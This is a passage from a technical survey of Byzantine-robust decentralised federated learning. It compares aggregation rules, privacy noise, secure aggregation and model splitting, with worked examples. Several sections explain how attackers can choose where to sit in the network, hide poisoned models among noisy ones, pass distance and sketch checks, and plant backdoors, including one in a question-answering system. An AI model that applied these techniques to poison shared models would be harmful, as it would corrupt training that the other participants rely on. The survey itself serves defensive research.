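CS₊ is also a clipping rule, but each client sets its threshold from the models it has just received. With equal weights, the threshold is the 2*b*-th largest distance between a neighbour's model and the client's own. In the example with the poisoned 100, the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 99, so for *b* = 1 the threshold is the second largest, 0.2. The clipped differences add up to 0.4, and with a step of one fifth the client moves to 1.08. The threshold shrinks as the honest models converge. A fixed threshold doesn't, and Gaucher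 and colleagues show that it can't satisfy their robustness condition.

Even a robust rule leaves some error. Every exchange reduces disagreement but lets attackers shift the honest average slightly, and these shifts can add up. In training, the long-run error grows with the Byzantine weight and with how much the clients' data differ.

Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack for graphs that finds the two parts of the honest network most weakly connected to each other and pushes them in opposite directions. On MNIST, this attack did more damage to self-centred clipping and IOS than the older attack that pushes neighbours apart, while CS₊ held up well.

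### Where the attackers sit

Most tests place the attackers at random or in fixed positions, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, ask which clients an attacker should compromise if it can choose. They score a set *B* of compromised clients by how much of its influence reaches the set *H* of honest clients over *T* rounds:

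$$\Phi_T(B)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

On the line A–B–C with weights of 1/3 on the links, compromising B gives a score of 0.67 after two rounds, and compromising A gives 0.39. B reaches both of the others directly, while A reaches C only through B. To choose several clients, the attacker adds whichever client raises the score most, then tries swapping individual clients until no swap helps. The attacker has to know the graph but needs no training runs.

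In tests with 50 clients, five of them compromised, the best positions for the attackers depended on the graph. Targeting the clients with the most links worked well on graphs with a few highly connected hubs but badly on others. Using the score to choose positions worked well on all six types of graph. On a graph with a densely linked core, a backdoor succeeded on 17% of marked inputs when the attackers were placed at random and about 61% when they were placed using the score, with the attackers and their training data otherwise the same.

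Gabrielli and Tolomei then repeated two of the experiments on BALANCE, with 20 clients and four attackers, changing only the attackers' positions in the network. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. In some cases, BALANCE spread the backdoor further than plain averaging did. Attackers train a backdoored model normally on partly altered data, so it can resemble an honest model and pass the distance check, while BALANCE may reject some honest models.

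However, they used a much looser limit than Fang and colleagues' default. A neighbour's model could differ from the client's by up to 150% of the length of the client's model at first, and by up to 91% at the end. The neighbours' average also counted for 75% of the result instead of 50%, so the success rates don't show what would happen with the default settings. The comparison between placements is still fair because both used the same settings. It shows that a defence that passes a test with one placement can fail with another.

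A client that collects more models depends less on where the attackers are in the network. In *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026), clients pass models one way around a ring, and each keeps the latest models from the 2*b* clients before it. If at most *b* clients in the whole network are Byzantine, at least half of these models come from honest clients, wherever the attackers are. The client compares each model with the median, discards those that deviate sharply in a few parameters, and averages the *b* remaining models with the lowest loss on its own data. With 33 Byzantine clients out of 100, accuracy on MNIST was 93.5–94.9%.

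A rival method that keeps a single model reached only 29.4–38.1%, but Sinha and colleagues attribute much of that gap to transmission noise, which averaging reduces. The drawback of FedSharp is that each client has to receive 66 models per round, compared with two in an ordinary ring.

### What a client must compute for each rule

| Rule | Computed from the neighbours' models | Role of the client's own model | Needed in advance |
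|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | The order of the values for every parameter, and the average of those that remain | One model among the others | Number of values to cut |
| Self-centred clipping | Each model's distance from the client's own, and the average of the clipped differences | Reference point | Threshold |
| CS₊ | The same distances, ranked, and the sum of the clipped differences | Reference point | Limit on Byzantine weight |
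| IOS | Each model's distance from a running average, and the average of those that remain | The client never discards it | Number of Byzantine neighbours |
| BALANCE | Each model's distance from the client's own, and the average of the accepted models | Reference point, with a fixed share of the result | Limit and how fast it tightens |
| UBAR | Each model's distance from the client's own, and its loss on the client's data | Reference point for both | Share of Byzantine neighbours |

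In plain D-PSGD, a client receives its neighbours' whole models, so it can apply any of these rules without further messages. If it could not read the whole models, the rule would determine how much it needed to know about them. For BALANCE, it would need one distance per neighbour to decide which models to accept, and then only the average of the accepted models. IOS requires new distances each time the client discards a model. For trimmed mean, a client with five models of 124,000 parameters each has to sort 124,000 lists of five numbers. UBAR requires running a neighbour's model on the client's own records.

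## Does privacy noise weaken the defences against poisoning?

Privacy noise weakens the defences if clients add it to their models before sending them. Clients can still read the noisy models and apply any robust aggregation rule to them, but most rules detect poisoned models by their distance from the others. Noise pushes honest models so far apart that a poisoned one may no longer stand out. How much the noise weakens the defence depends on the rule, the size of the model and how many models each client can compare.

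Ye and colleagues carried out the main study of this problem on graphs. Their clients clip each record's gradient to a maximum length $\tau$ and add Gaussian noise to the trained model before sending it. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of $C\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $C$ is the noise level. The neighbours combine the models they receive using trimmed mean, self-centred clipping or IOS.

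### How a poisoned model hides among noisy ones

Ye and colleagues trained a softmax regression, a simple classifier, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The classifier has ten outputs, each with 784 weights and a bias, for a total of 7,850 parameters. With a clipping threshold of 1, one training step moves a model by at most $\alpha$. Two honest clients that start a round with the same model are therefore at most $2\alpha$ apart before they add noise.

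At the lowest noise level they tested, $C=0.2$, the noise on one model has a typical length of

$$0.2\,\alpha\,\sqrt{7850}\approx 17.7\,\alpha$$

The two clients' noises are independent, so they separate the models by $\sqrt2\times17.7\alpha$, or about $25\alpha$, which is 25 times the longest possible training step. This distance varies by only about $0.2\alpha$ across pairs of honest clients, so it carries almost no information about their gradients.

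An attacker can exploit this by sending the shared starting model, shifted by $17.7\alpha$ in a harmful direction. This poisoned model is also about $25\alpha$ from each honest one, so a rule that compares distances can't distinguish it from them. If the victim averages nine models with equal weights, the shift moves its model by about $2\alpha$, twice as far as any honest training step could. The attacker can push in the same direction every round, while the honest clients' noise changes direction randomly and partly cancels.

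Clipping has the same problem. A threshold of $2\alpha$ would suit the models before noise is added, but once they are noisy it shortens the differences between honest models to less than a tenth of their length and slows agreement. A threshold of $25\alpha$ preserves these differences but also leaves the attacker's shift unclipped. The problem is worse for larger models. With 124,000 parameters and the same noise level, two honest models would lie about $100\alpha$ apart.

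### Two numbers that describe a robust rule

Ye and colleagues summarise a robust rule with two numbers. The *contraction constant* $\rho$ measures how far the rule's result can stray from an average of honest models only. Let $\hat x_i$ be a weighted average of client *i*'s own model and those of its honest neighbours, with weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1. If $A_i$ is the rule's actual result and $\tilde x_j$ are the noisy models, $\rho$ must satisfy

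$$\lVert A_i-\hat x_i\rVert\;\le\;\rho\,\max_{j}\lVert\tilde x_j-\hat x_i\rVert$$

where the maximum runs over the same honest models. In the earlier example, the client held 1.0, its honest neighbours sent 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and a cautious attacker sent 1.25. The honest average is 1.05, and the farthest honest model is 0.15 away from it. IOS returned 1.1375, which is off by 0.0875, so with equal weights $\rho$ must be at least 0.0875/0.15, or 0.58.

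The inequality shows why noise and poisoning make each other worse. It limits the rule's error to a multiple of the spread of the honest models, so if noise makes that spread ten times as large, the same rule's error can also be ten times as large.

The *skewness* $\chi^2$ measures uneven influence. With *h* honest clients,

$$\chi^2=\frac1h\sum_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}-1\Big)^2$$

The inner sum is the total weight that honest clients give to client *j*. If three clients have total weights of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the skewness is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. The skewness is zero when every client has the same total weight.

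### The trade-off in the theorems

Using these numbers, Ye and colleagues prove one bound on the model's error after long training and another on the privacy loss:

$$\text{learning error}=O\big((\rho^2+\chi^2)(\varphi^2+C^2)+\max\{M-\tau,0\}^2\big)$$

$$\text{privacy loss}=O\Big(\frac{\varphi^2K}{C^2}\Big)$$

Here *M* is the maximum gradient length, $\varphi$ is the smaller of *M* and $\tau$, and *K* is the number of rounds. The last term of the error comes from clipping gradients below their original length and doesn't depend on the noise or the rule.

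Raising $C$ hides each record better, which lowers the privacy loss. It also moves the honest models further apart, which raises the error by an amount that $\rho^2+\chi^2$ determines. Without attackers, clients can average normally, $\rho$ and $\chi$ are both zero, and the noise's contribution to the error fades as training continues. With attackers, part of that contribution remains however long the clients train.

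The short formula also omits the number of parameters, *D*, which multiplies $C^2$ in the full bound. For the softmax regression, $DC^2$ is 314 while $\varphi^2$ is 1, so, ignoring constants, the noise contributes hundreds of times more to the remaining error than the gradients do.

Training for longer doesn't solve the problem if clients keep the same level of privacy. The privacy loss depends on $K/C^2$, so ten times as many rounds require ten times the noise variance. The extra rounds roughly make up for the extra noise when there are no attackers, but when there are, the part of the error bound that doesn't shrink with more rounds becomes ten times larger.

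### Where an epsilon of 4.72 comes from

The exact privacy guarantee protects single records, even if every other client is curious and they all pool their messages. If each client has *S* records,

$$\varepsilon=r+2\sqrt{r\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad r=\frac{14\,\varphi^2K}{C^2S^2}$$

In the main experiment, ten honest clients split the 60,000 training images equally, 6,000 each. They train for 50,000 rounds with $C=0.2$, $\varphi=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$.

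1. $r=14\times50{,}000/(0.2^2\times6{,}000^2)=700{,}000/1{,}440{,}000\approx0.486$
2. $\ln(1/\delta)=\ln 10{,}000\approx9.21$
3. $\varepsilon\approx0.486+2\sqrt{0.486\times9.21}\approx0.49+4.23=4.72$

Ye and colleagues also ran a network of 100 clients, 70 of them honest. Each honest client then holds about 857 of the same 60,000 images, and $r$ rises to $700{,}000/(0.2^2\times857^2)\approx23.8$. This makes $\varepsilon$ about $23.8+29.6=53.4$, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise is the same, but each record enters the batches seven times as often.

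To get back to 4.72, the clients would need seven times as much noise, with $C=1.4$. Two honest models would then be about $175\alpha$ apart instead of $25\alpha$. The conflict between privacy and defence is therefore worst for clients with small datasets, which also have the most to gain from training together.

### The experiments on MNIST

The main network had ten honest and two Byzantine clients, with each possible link present with a probability of 0.7. In one version the honest clients held random shares of the data, and in the other each held images of a single digit. Ye and colleagues tuned each rule's parameters to give the best results and tested five attacks:

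- Gaussian: the attackers send random numbers.
- Sign-flipping: they send the average of the victim's honest neighbours, multiplied by −1.
- Isolating: they leave the victim with its own model, as in the sandtrap attack.
- AGR: they shift the honest average against the sign of each of its parameters.
- ALIE: they shift each parameter of the honest average by a multiple of its standard deviation among the honest models.

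ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") benefits most directly from noise, because noise increases the standard deviation that sets the size of its shift.

Without attackers, every method worked well with noise. Under the Gaussian, isolating and ALIE attacks, all three robust rules did much better than plain averaging but worse than they did without an attack, and noise widened that gap. The sign-flipping and AGR attacks did the most damage. The table gives the researchers' estimates of $\rho^2+\chi^2$ and the results of these two attacks on the smaller network.

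| Rule | $\rho^2+\chi^2$, 12 clients | $\rho^2+\chi^2$, 100 clients | Two strongest attacks, no noise | Two strongest attacks, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.06 | 2.91 | unstable | failed |
| Self-centred clipping | 2.77 | 3.63 | unstable | failed |
| IOS | 0.11 | 0.29 | worked | worked |

The ranking agrees with the theory. However, trimmed mean and clipping were already unstable without noise, and adding it made them fail. The results on the larger network followed the same pattern.

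Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 reduced the calculated $\varepsilon$ from 4.72 to 3.04, 2.24 and 1.77, and also reduced accuracy under attack. The formula for $\varepsilon$ relies on a lemma whose conditions hold at 0.2 but not at the three higher levels. Since extra noise can't weaken privacy, the proven value there is still 4.72.

The noise did stop one privacy attack. Ye and colleagues surrounded a victim with curious clients and had it train on a single image of the digit zero. Gradient inversion recovered the image only when the victim added no noise.

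### What the theorems leave out

The bound on the learning error doesn't formally cover any of the three rules in these experiments. It requires

$$\rho<\frac{\lambda}{8\sqrt h}$$

where $\lambda$ is at most 1 and measures how well the honest clients' models mix. With ten honest clients, $\rho$ must be below 0.04. IOS has an estimated $\rho$ of 0.33, and the other two rules have 1.4 and 1.7. On a complete graph, IOS has a $\rho$ of one divided by the number of honest clients when there is a single attacker, so it meets the condition only with at least 65 honest clients.

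Even the estimate for IOS is optimistic, because it matches the researchers' formula for the case where IOS has discarded every poisoned model. If some survive, their formula gives a $\rho$ of 15 instead of 0.33 on the same network. Noise makes this more likely because it makes poisoned models harder for IOS to detect.

The theory also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Softmax regression with the penalty term that Ye and colleagues add meets this assumption, but neural networks don't. The experiments used a step size that shrinks more slowly than the theorems require, and the paper shows accuracy as curves without a table. The results therefore support the claims that noise makes poisoning more damaging and that the choice of rule matters a great deal, but they can't be used to predict how much accuracy a neural network would lose.

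### Results with a central server

More is known about federated learning, where a curious server receives noisy gradients from all clients. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that the two protections were practically incompatible for large models. The proofs for the robust rules of the time required the spread of honest gradients to stay below a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length. Privacy noise adds spread proportional to $\sqrt d/b$, where *d* is the number of parameters and *b* the batch size. Larger batches need less noise because each record has less influence on the gradient.

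Batches therefore have to grow with the square root of the model's size, or the share of Byzantine clients has to shrink. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, this means batches of more than 5,000 examples. The aggregation rules Krum and the median also need the batch to grow with the square root of the number of clients.

The researchers tested this on a 69-parameter model that detects phishing websites, with 11 clients, 5 of them Byzantine. The server used minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the group of gradients that lie closest together. With batches of 50, training withstood either the attacks or the noise, but the defence was noticeably weaker against both at once. Training withstood both with batches of 500, whereas batches of 10 were enough without noise or attacks. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021),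 a follow-up on Fashion-MNIST, found that the batch size and the choice of aggregation rule made little difference unless training used both privacy noise and a defence against Byzantine clients.

These conditions are sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so they didn't show that every method must fail. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, settled the question with a lower bound. If *n* clients have *m* records each and *f* of the clients may be Byzantine, any private and robust algorithm has an error of at least the order of

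$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}+\frac fn\cdot\frac1{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac fn\,G^2$$

where *G* measures how much the clients' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third the cost of robustness alone. The middle term appears only when an algorithm has to provide both.

The middle term is *f*/*d* times the first, which comes from privacy alone. With ten attackers and 7,850 parameters, that is only about 0.13%, so the unavoidable conflict between privacy and defence against poisoning is small. Common aggregation rules do much worse. The median's guarantee has an extra factor of *d* in the middle term, which makes that term ten times as large as the first.

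The difference comes from how a rule measures variation between models. In the MNIST example, the noise on a model has length $17.7\alpha$, but it is spread over 7,850 directions, with only about $0.2\alpha$ in each. The attacker's shift of $17.7\alpha$ lies in a single direction. A rule that measures total distance can't distinguish the two, but a rule that measures variation along the direction where the models vary most can.

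The 2023 paper's rule, SMEA, finds the group of *n* − *f* gradients whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. It matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex losses. But with 100 clients and 10 attackers, SMEA would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

### Shared noise and a faster filter

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) made this practical with an algorithm called CafCor. Each pair of clients adds cancelling noise, as in DECOR. The server then runs a filter for at most 2*f* passes, each time finding the direction in which the gradients spread most and reducing the weight of those that contribute most to that spread.

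Cancelling noise is hard to combine with robust rules, because a rule that drops a client leaves the noise that client shared with others uncancelled. In the DECOR example, A, B and C had updates of 6, 3 and 0 and sent 46, −12 and −25. The average of all three messages is 3, the same as the average of the updates. If a rule discards C, the average of the other two messages is 17 instead of 4.5, because the noise of 25 that B shared with C no longer cancels. Taking the median instead gives −12, although the median of the updates is 3.

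CafCor limits this damage by spreading the noise over many pairs, so each pair's share is small. Its error is of the order of $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. Without attackers, the error is of the order of $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ for independent local noise and $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for a trusted server. Ignoring constants, CafCor's error with 100 clients and 5 attackers is six times that of the trusted server and about a seventeenth of that of local noise. If the server used trimmed mean instead, the bound would be five times that of local noise.

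In tests with 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with local noise barely exceeded 30%. When the malicious clients also told the server their seeds, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. The privacy guarantee in these tests covered each client's whole dataset, but only with $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 40, so the results don't show that CafCor works with strong privacy.

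*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for non-convex losses without assuming that gradients have a maximum length. The error bound still contains a term that grows with both the share of Byzantine clients and the number of parameters.

All of these methods have to protect clients' data from a curious server. A trusted server can inspect the exact gradients and add noise only to the result, and according to the 2023 trilemma paper, privacy and robustness then help each other. The conflict arises because clients who don't trust the server add noise before anyone has filtered out the poisoned updates. Touat and colleagues designed GISKARD, which uses cryptography to add the noise after aggregation without a trusted server.

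### Which of these results apply to graphs

The lower bound also applies to decentralised learning, because a server could run any decentralised algorithm by passing on the clients' messages and taking a median of their final models. If a decentralised algorithm could beat the bound while protecting every message, this server could too, contradicting the bound. The proof of the middle term assumes $\varepsilon$ below 1, so it doesn't cover the settings in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

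The matching guarantees for SMEA and CafCor don't carry over to sparse graphs, because they rely on comparing many models. A group of *m* models can vary in at most *m* − 1 directions, so the largest squared spread in one direction is at least 1/(*m* − 1) of the total. A server with 90 honest clients can therefore reduce the relevant squared spread by a factor of up to 89. On a torus, a client with one Byzantine neighbour has four honest models including its own, so the factor is at most 3. On a ring, a client with one Byzantine neighbour has two honest models, which differ in only one direction, so a rule like SMEA has no advantage.

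Shared noise has a similar weakness on sparse graphs. A client with two neighbours has to add a lot of noise on each link, and a rule that discards one neighbour leaves much of that noise uncancelled. On a complete graph, each client could run CafCor's filter itself, but an attacker could send different gradients to different clients, which CafCor's analysis of the server setting doesn't cover.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ImprovDML*, tried to improve on Ye and colleagues' method directly on graphs. They argue that rules such as IOS add to the error because their result can fall outside the region spanned by the honest models. Their algorithm instead computes a point guaranteed to lie inside that region, but the guarantee requires fewer than $N/(d+1)$ Byzantine neighbours, where *N* is the client's number of neighbours and *d* is the number of model parameters. With 7,850 parameters,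 a client would need more than 7,851 neighbours to tolerate a single Byzantine one.

They also replace differential privacy with *concentrated geo-privacy*, which protects less the more two datasets differ. The improved trade-off therefore comes partly from a different definition of privacy. Liu and colleagues also note that the pairwise accounting used for Muffliato doesn't apply if Byzantine clients can see every message in the network, so clients that expect such attackers need more noise for the same guarantee.

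### When noise helps against poisoning

Noise can reduce the harm from a few poisoned training records. Suppose someone adds altered records to the data of an honest hospital, which clips its gradients and adds noise to them. With batches of 32 and a clipping threshold of 1, replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2/32, or 0.0625, while the noise on every parameter has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this benefit against targeted attacks such as backdoors, but not against Byzantine clients.

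Differential privacy also limits the harm from poisoning. Ignoring $\delta$, altering *k* records can make any outcome at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, two altered records could raise a 1% chance of a backdoor to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=4.72$, a single altered record could raise a 0.1% chance to as much as 11%, so the guarantee is useful only when the privacy is strong and few records are altered. The 2023 trilemma paper cites a result that local privacy and robustness don't conflict when attackers can alter data only before the noise is added.

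Noise can also hinder attackers who need to steal data before poisoning a model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server reconstructs clients' data from their updates and uses it to plant a backdoor in a question-answering system. Noise made the reconstructions less accurate and the system clearly less useful, but the backdoor survived. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) presents further backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning.

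Gradient clipping and noise don't limit what a Byzantine client on a graph can send, because it can skip both. Noise also doesn't prevent the state-override attack if the victim averages the same noisy models that it and its neighbours send out, because the attacker can read those models too.

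## Can poisoning defences work when models are hidden or split?

Most poisoning defences fail under secure aggregation, and only some work on split models. Noise makes a poisoned model harder to recognise, but a client can still inspect each model it receives. With secure aggregation, the client receives only the sum of the models, and with Shatter it receives separate chunks of models from unknown senders.

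When models are hidden or split, whether a defence remains usable depends on what it compares. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules that filter whole models by the distances between them, such as Krum, from rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median. Clients can also score a neighbour's behaviour over many rounds, or check with each other whether it sent everyone the same model.

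| Defence | Under secure aggregation | With anonymous chunks | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, median | No separate values to sort | Works for each parameter if enough copies arrive | Runs, but honest values spread out |
| Self-centred clipping, CS₊ | Can clip only the average | Can clip each chunk | Runs, but distances mostly measure noise |
| IOS | No single model to discard | Can discard a chunk, but not its sender's other chunks | Discards honest models more often |
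| BALANCE | Can accept or reject only the average | Can accept or reject each chunk | Runs, but distances mostly measure noise |
| UBAR | Can test only the average on its own data | Must fill in the rest of the model first | Runs on less accurate models |
| Scores over many rounds | No sender to score | Can score a virtual node, but not its owner | Runs with less reliable scores |
| Comparing copies | Fails if each copy has its own masks | Possible among recipients of the same chunk | Fails if each copy has its own noise |

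No published experiments seem to test poisoning attacks on CESAR or Shatter, so the entries for hidden and split models are inferred from how these schemes work.

### What a client can do with a sum

In the earlier example, a client held 1.0, its honest neighbours sent 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker sent 100. Under secure aggregation, the client learns only the sum of its neighbours' values, 103.2. The average of all five values is 20.84, while the four honest values average 1.05. Honest models don't differ this much, so the client can tell that something is wrong, but not which neighbour is responsible, because the sum would be the same if all four had sent 25.8.

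The client could clip the average instead of the individual models. With a threshold of 0.3, it would move from 1.0 to 1.3, compared with 1.1 when it clipped each model separately. Clipping the average limits how far the client moves but lets the attacker choose the direction, because the attacker's difference of 99 is much larger than the honest neighbours' total of 0.2.

Alternatively, the client could reject any suspicious average and keep its own model. An attacker could then send 100, or any other absurdly large number, every round, and the client would never learn from anyone. The sandtrap attack achieves the same result, but it requires the attacker to know the victim's model and the sum of its neighbours' models.

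Clients could identify the attacker by comparing a sum that includes a suspect's update with one that leaves it out. Colluders use the same subtraction to expose an honest client's update, so a protocol that prevents this leak also stops clients from identifying the attacker this way.

An attacker can also corrupt the sum through its masks. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary secure aggregation guarantees privacy but not a correct result. If an honest client adds an agreed mask of 50 and the attacker subtracts only 30, the sum is 20 too high, and the recipient can't tell which of the two deviated.

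### What hiding models takes away from the attacker

Secure aggregation also restricts attackers. To plant a model of −5 in the example, the state-override attacker had to know that the other four values added up to 4.2. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation can eliminate this attack because the attacker no longer sees the individual models.

However, the attacker needs only the sum of the models. If it is linked to the victim and all the victim's other neighbours, and to no one else, secure aggregation gives it the sum of 4.2. It can then send −29.2, as before. On a complete graph, every client has these links. The attacker must receive its sum before sending its own value, or use the previous round's sum. Hiding the models therefore prevents state-override only if the attacker can't match its victim's links or pool sums with an accomplice.

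The protection is stronger against attacks that need the victim's own model. In the sandtrap attack, the attacker has to know which model to hold the victim at. In Pasquini and colleagues' *echo attack*, the attacker sends each neighbour's update back to it, which makes the neighbour overfit its own data and leak more. This attack raised the generalisation error fourfold, but an attacker that receives only sums can't carry it out.

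### Proving that a hidden model is small

One partial fix is to make each client prove that its hidden update isn't too large. In RoFL, a client commits to its update, which fixes the values without revealing them. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's length is below a limit without revealing anything else about it. The server discards updates with invalid proofs and checks that the masks cancel correctly.

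*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar guarantee with three rounds of messages per aggregation, whereas an earlier protocol needed 9 to 13 rounds with 1,000 clients. Malicious clients can still misreport their inputs, but only within the permitted range. Both systems rely on a server to check the proofs. Without one, every client would have to check its neighbours' proofs itself.

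The limit stops the crudest attacks. In RoFL's experiments, one client among the 30 or 40 in a round could plant a backdoor in that single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, and a suitable limit prevented this. The limit worked less well against an attacker that took part in every round and targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. That attacker's backdoor worked on half of these inputs after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

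The share of malicious clients also mattered. On handwritten digits, attacks on common inputs almost always failed when up to 6.6% of participating clients were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. Lycklama and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom hold a large share for long, because a server draws clients at random from a huge pool. On a fixed sparse graph, a malicious neighbour takes part in every round and contributes a fifth of a client's average on a torus and a third on a ring. Honest clients elsewhere in the network dilute the attack, but such a graph lacks the conditions that made the limit useful in federated learning.

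Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, found that a limit on update length failed even against one malicious client out of 20. Their attacker knew every honest update and scaled its own to exactly the permitted length. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on normal images was 88%. This attacker knew more, and made up a larger share of the clients, than the single client that RoFL's limit stopped. The type of target matters too. Common inputs became much easier to poison, like rare ones, when Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to them.

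*PVBRF-ID* (2026) shows that a defence can be less effective when it can't read the updates. It tested backdoors on federated learning for detecting network intrusions. The backdoor always worked against plain averaging, clipping (limiting the length of updates) and a private filter, because backdoored updates are small and point in much the same direction as honest ones. Trimmed mean applied to readable updates reduced the success rate to about 5%. Combining clipping with noise reduced it to 15% at a moderate noise level and 9% at a high one, but the detection score fell from 0.708 to 0.680 and 0.615 respectively.

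The limit is harder to apply in decentralised learning because neighbours on a graph have no common global model. In federated learning, it applies to a client's change from the global model, which everyone knows. If neighbours instead have to prove that their whole model has a length of at most 1.5, the attacker in the example can send −1.5, and the average drops from 1.05 to 0.54. A limit of 0.3 around the client's own 1.0 would keep the average at 0.98 or above, but a neighbour would have to know the client's model to prove that its own was within the limit. The clients could all measure from their shared starting model, but they would then have to loosen the limit as training moves them away from it.

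### Revealing a summary of a hidden model

Clients could also reveal a short summary of each hidden model, so that recipients can estimate the distances between models. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) uses a *sketch*, which divides the parameters into a small number of groups and adds up each group with randomly chosen signs. The aim is to save bandwidth, since a client downloads a neighbour's full model only if its sketch looks acceptable.

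An attacker who knows how clients compute a sketch can easily build a poisoned model with the same sketch as an honest one. If the sketch adds two parameters, for example, an honest model (3, 5) and a poisoned model (103, −95) both give 8. Rangwala and colleagues prove that any public linear summary has this weakness, so a filter that relies on the summary alone can be poisoned. In their system, SketchGuard, clients commit to their models before anyone draws the random signs and groups used in the sketch, and recipients recheck every model they download. SketchGuard's test error was within 0.003 of the original filter's.

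Secure aggregation makes the recheck impossible because it reveals only the sum of the neighbours' models. The recipient could still check that the neighbours' sketches add up to the sketch of that sum. A mismatch would show that someone had lied about their model, but not who.

### Poisoned chunks

Shatter gives clients more information for defending against poisoning, because they can read the chunks they receive. In the earlier example, B held 20 for its second chunk and received 24, 18 and 22. If an attacker replaced the 24 with 500, the plain average would be 140. Trimming the highest and lowest values leaves 20 and 22, which average 21, the same as without the attack.

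But the number of copies varies. B had no copies of its fourth chunk and only two of its first, so if both were poisoned they would outvote its own value. A trimmed mean needs a limit on the number of poisoned copies, but a client doesn't know which of its neighbours are Byzantine, so it can't count them.

A client can also run BALANCE on each chunk, comparing it with the same part of its own model. This is no weaker than testing whole models, because squared distances and squared lengths add up over the chunks, so a model whose chunks all pass would also pass as a whole. However, when chunks are anonymous, the client can't tell which ones came from the same sender. If one chunk is badly poisoned, the client rejects it but may accept the attacker's other 15, whereas a whole-model test could have rejected all 16.

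The bigger problem is that a Byzantine client can run extra virtual nodes. Suppose there are 100 clients, one of them Byzantine, and each is supposed to run 16 virtual nodes with eight neighbours per node. If the Byzantine client runs only its 16, it supplies about 1% of the copies of each chunk. A client receives eight copies of each chunk on average, and the chance that more than two copies of a given chunk are poisoned is below 1 in 10,000. A trimmed mean that cuts two values from each end would almost always be enough.

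If the Byzantine client runs 396 virtual nodes, it supplies a fifth of all copies. The chance of more than two poisoned copies rises to about 22% per chunk, so the trimmed mean fails to remove the poison from three or four of the client's 16 chunks every round. Virtual nodes are lightweight processes, so running hundreds of them takes little compute. The attacker could also keep its 16 virtual nodes and have them all send the same chunk, which would give it 14% of that chunk's copies.

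Biswas and colleagues leave such active attacks to future work. Verifying the members' identities isn't enough to prevent them, because Shatter hides who owns each virtual node, even from the coordinator. Someone would have to check that each member runs only its share of virtual nodes without learning which ones belong to it.

By hiding ownership, Shatter also makes it harder to poison a chosen client than to poison the network as a whole. With 16 virtual nodes per client, each of the attacker's chunks has about an 8% chance of reaching a given victim in a round. The attacker doesn't know which other copies the victim receives, so it can't calculate a state-override message.

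Models can be split without hiding the sender. In ERIS, each aggregator can identify the sender of every piece, so it could trim outliers and keep a record of each sender. But a Byzantine aggregator could return arbitrary values, and if there were 16 aggregators, it would control a sixteenth of everyone's model.

### Catching a sender by comparing copies

On a graph, an attacker can send each neighbour a different model, but clients can detect this by comparing the copies they receive. *VALID* (2024) uses a *validated broadcast*, in which honest clients pass a message on to one another and raise an alarm if the copies differ. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) goes further by having clients agree on a common set of updates. It also scores senders by how close their updates are to the others' and how stable those updates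 are from round to round. When attackers trained on wrong labels and sent inconsistent models, this method was more accurate than BALANCE.

Rangwala and colleagues consider an attacker that commits to a different model for each neighbour. Every copy matches its own commitment, so the neighbours also have to compare commitments to detect the attack.

Comparing copies fails with Zip-DL, because honest clients send different copies on purpose. When B's update was 3, it sent 8 to A and −1 to C, so a difference of 9 between copies is no evidence of cheating. The noise also leaves a lot of room for an attacker. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ before the client makes it sum to zero, two honest copies of a model with *d* parameters typically differ by

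$$\sigma\sqrt{2d}$$

For the classifier of about 90,000 parameters in the Zip-DL experiments, the distance between two neighbours' copies is about $424\sigma$. A Byzantine client can send two neighbours copies that are equally far apart to push them in opposite directions, and a check on that distance would not detect this. Biswas and colleagues consider only honest-but-curious clients, so they didn't test this attack.

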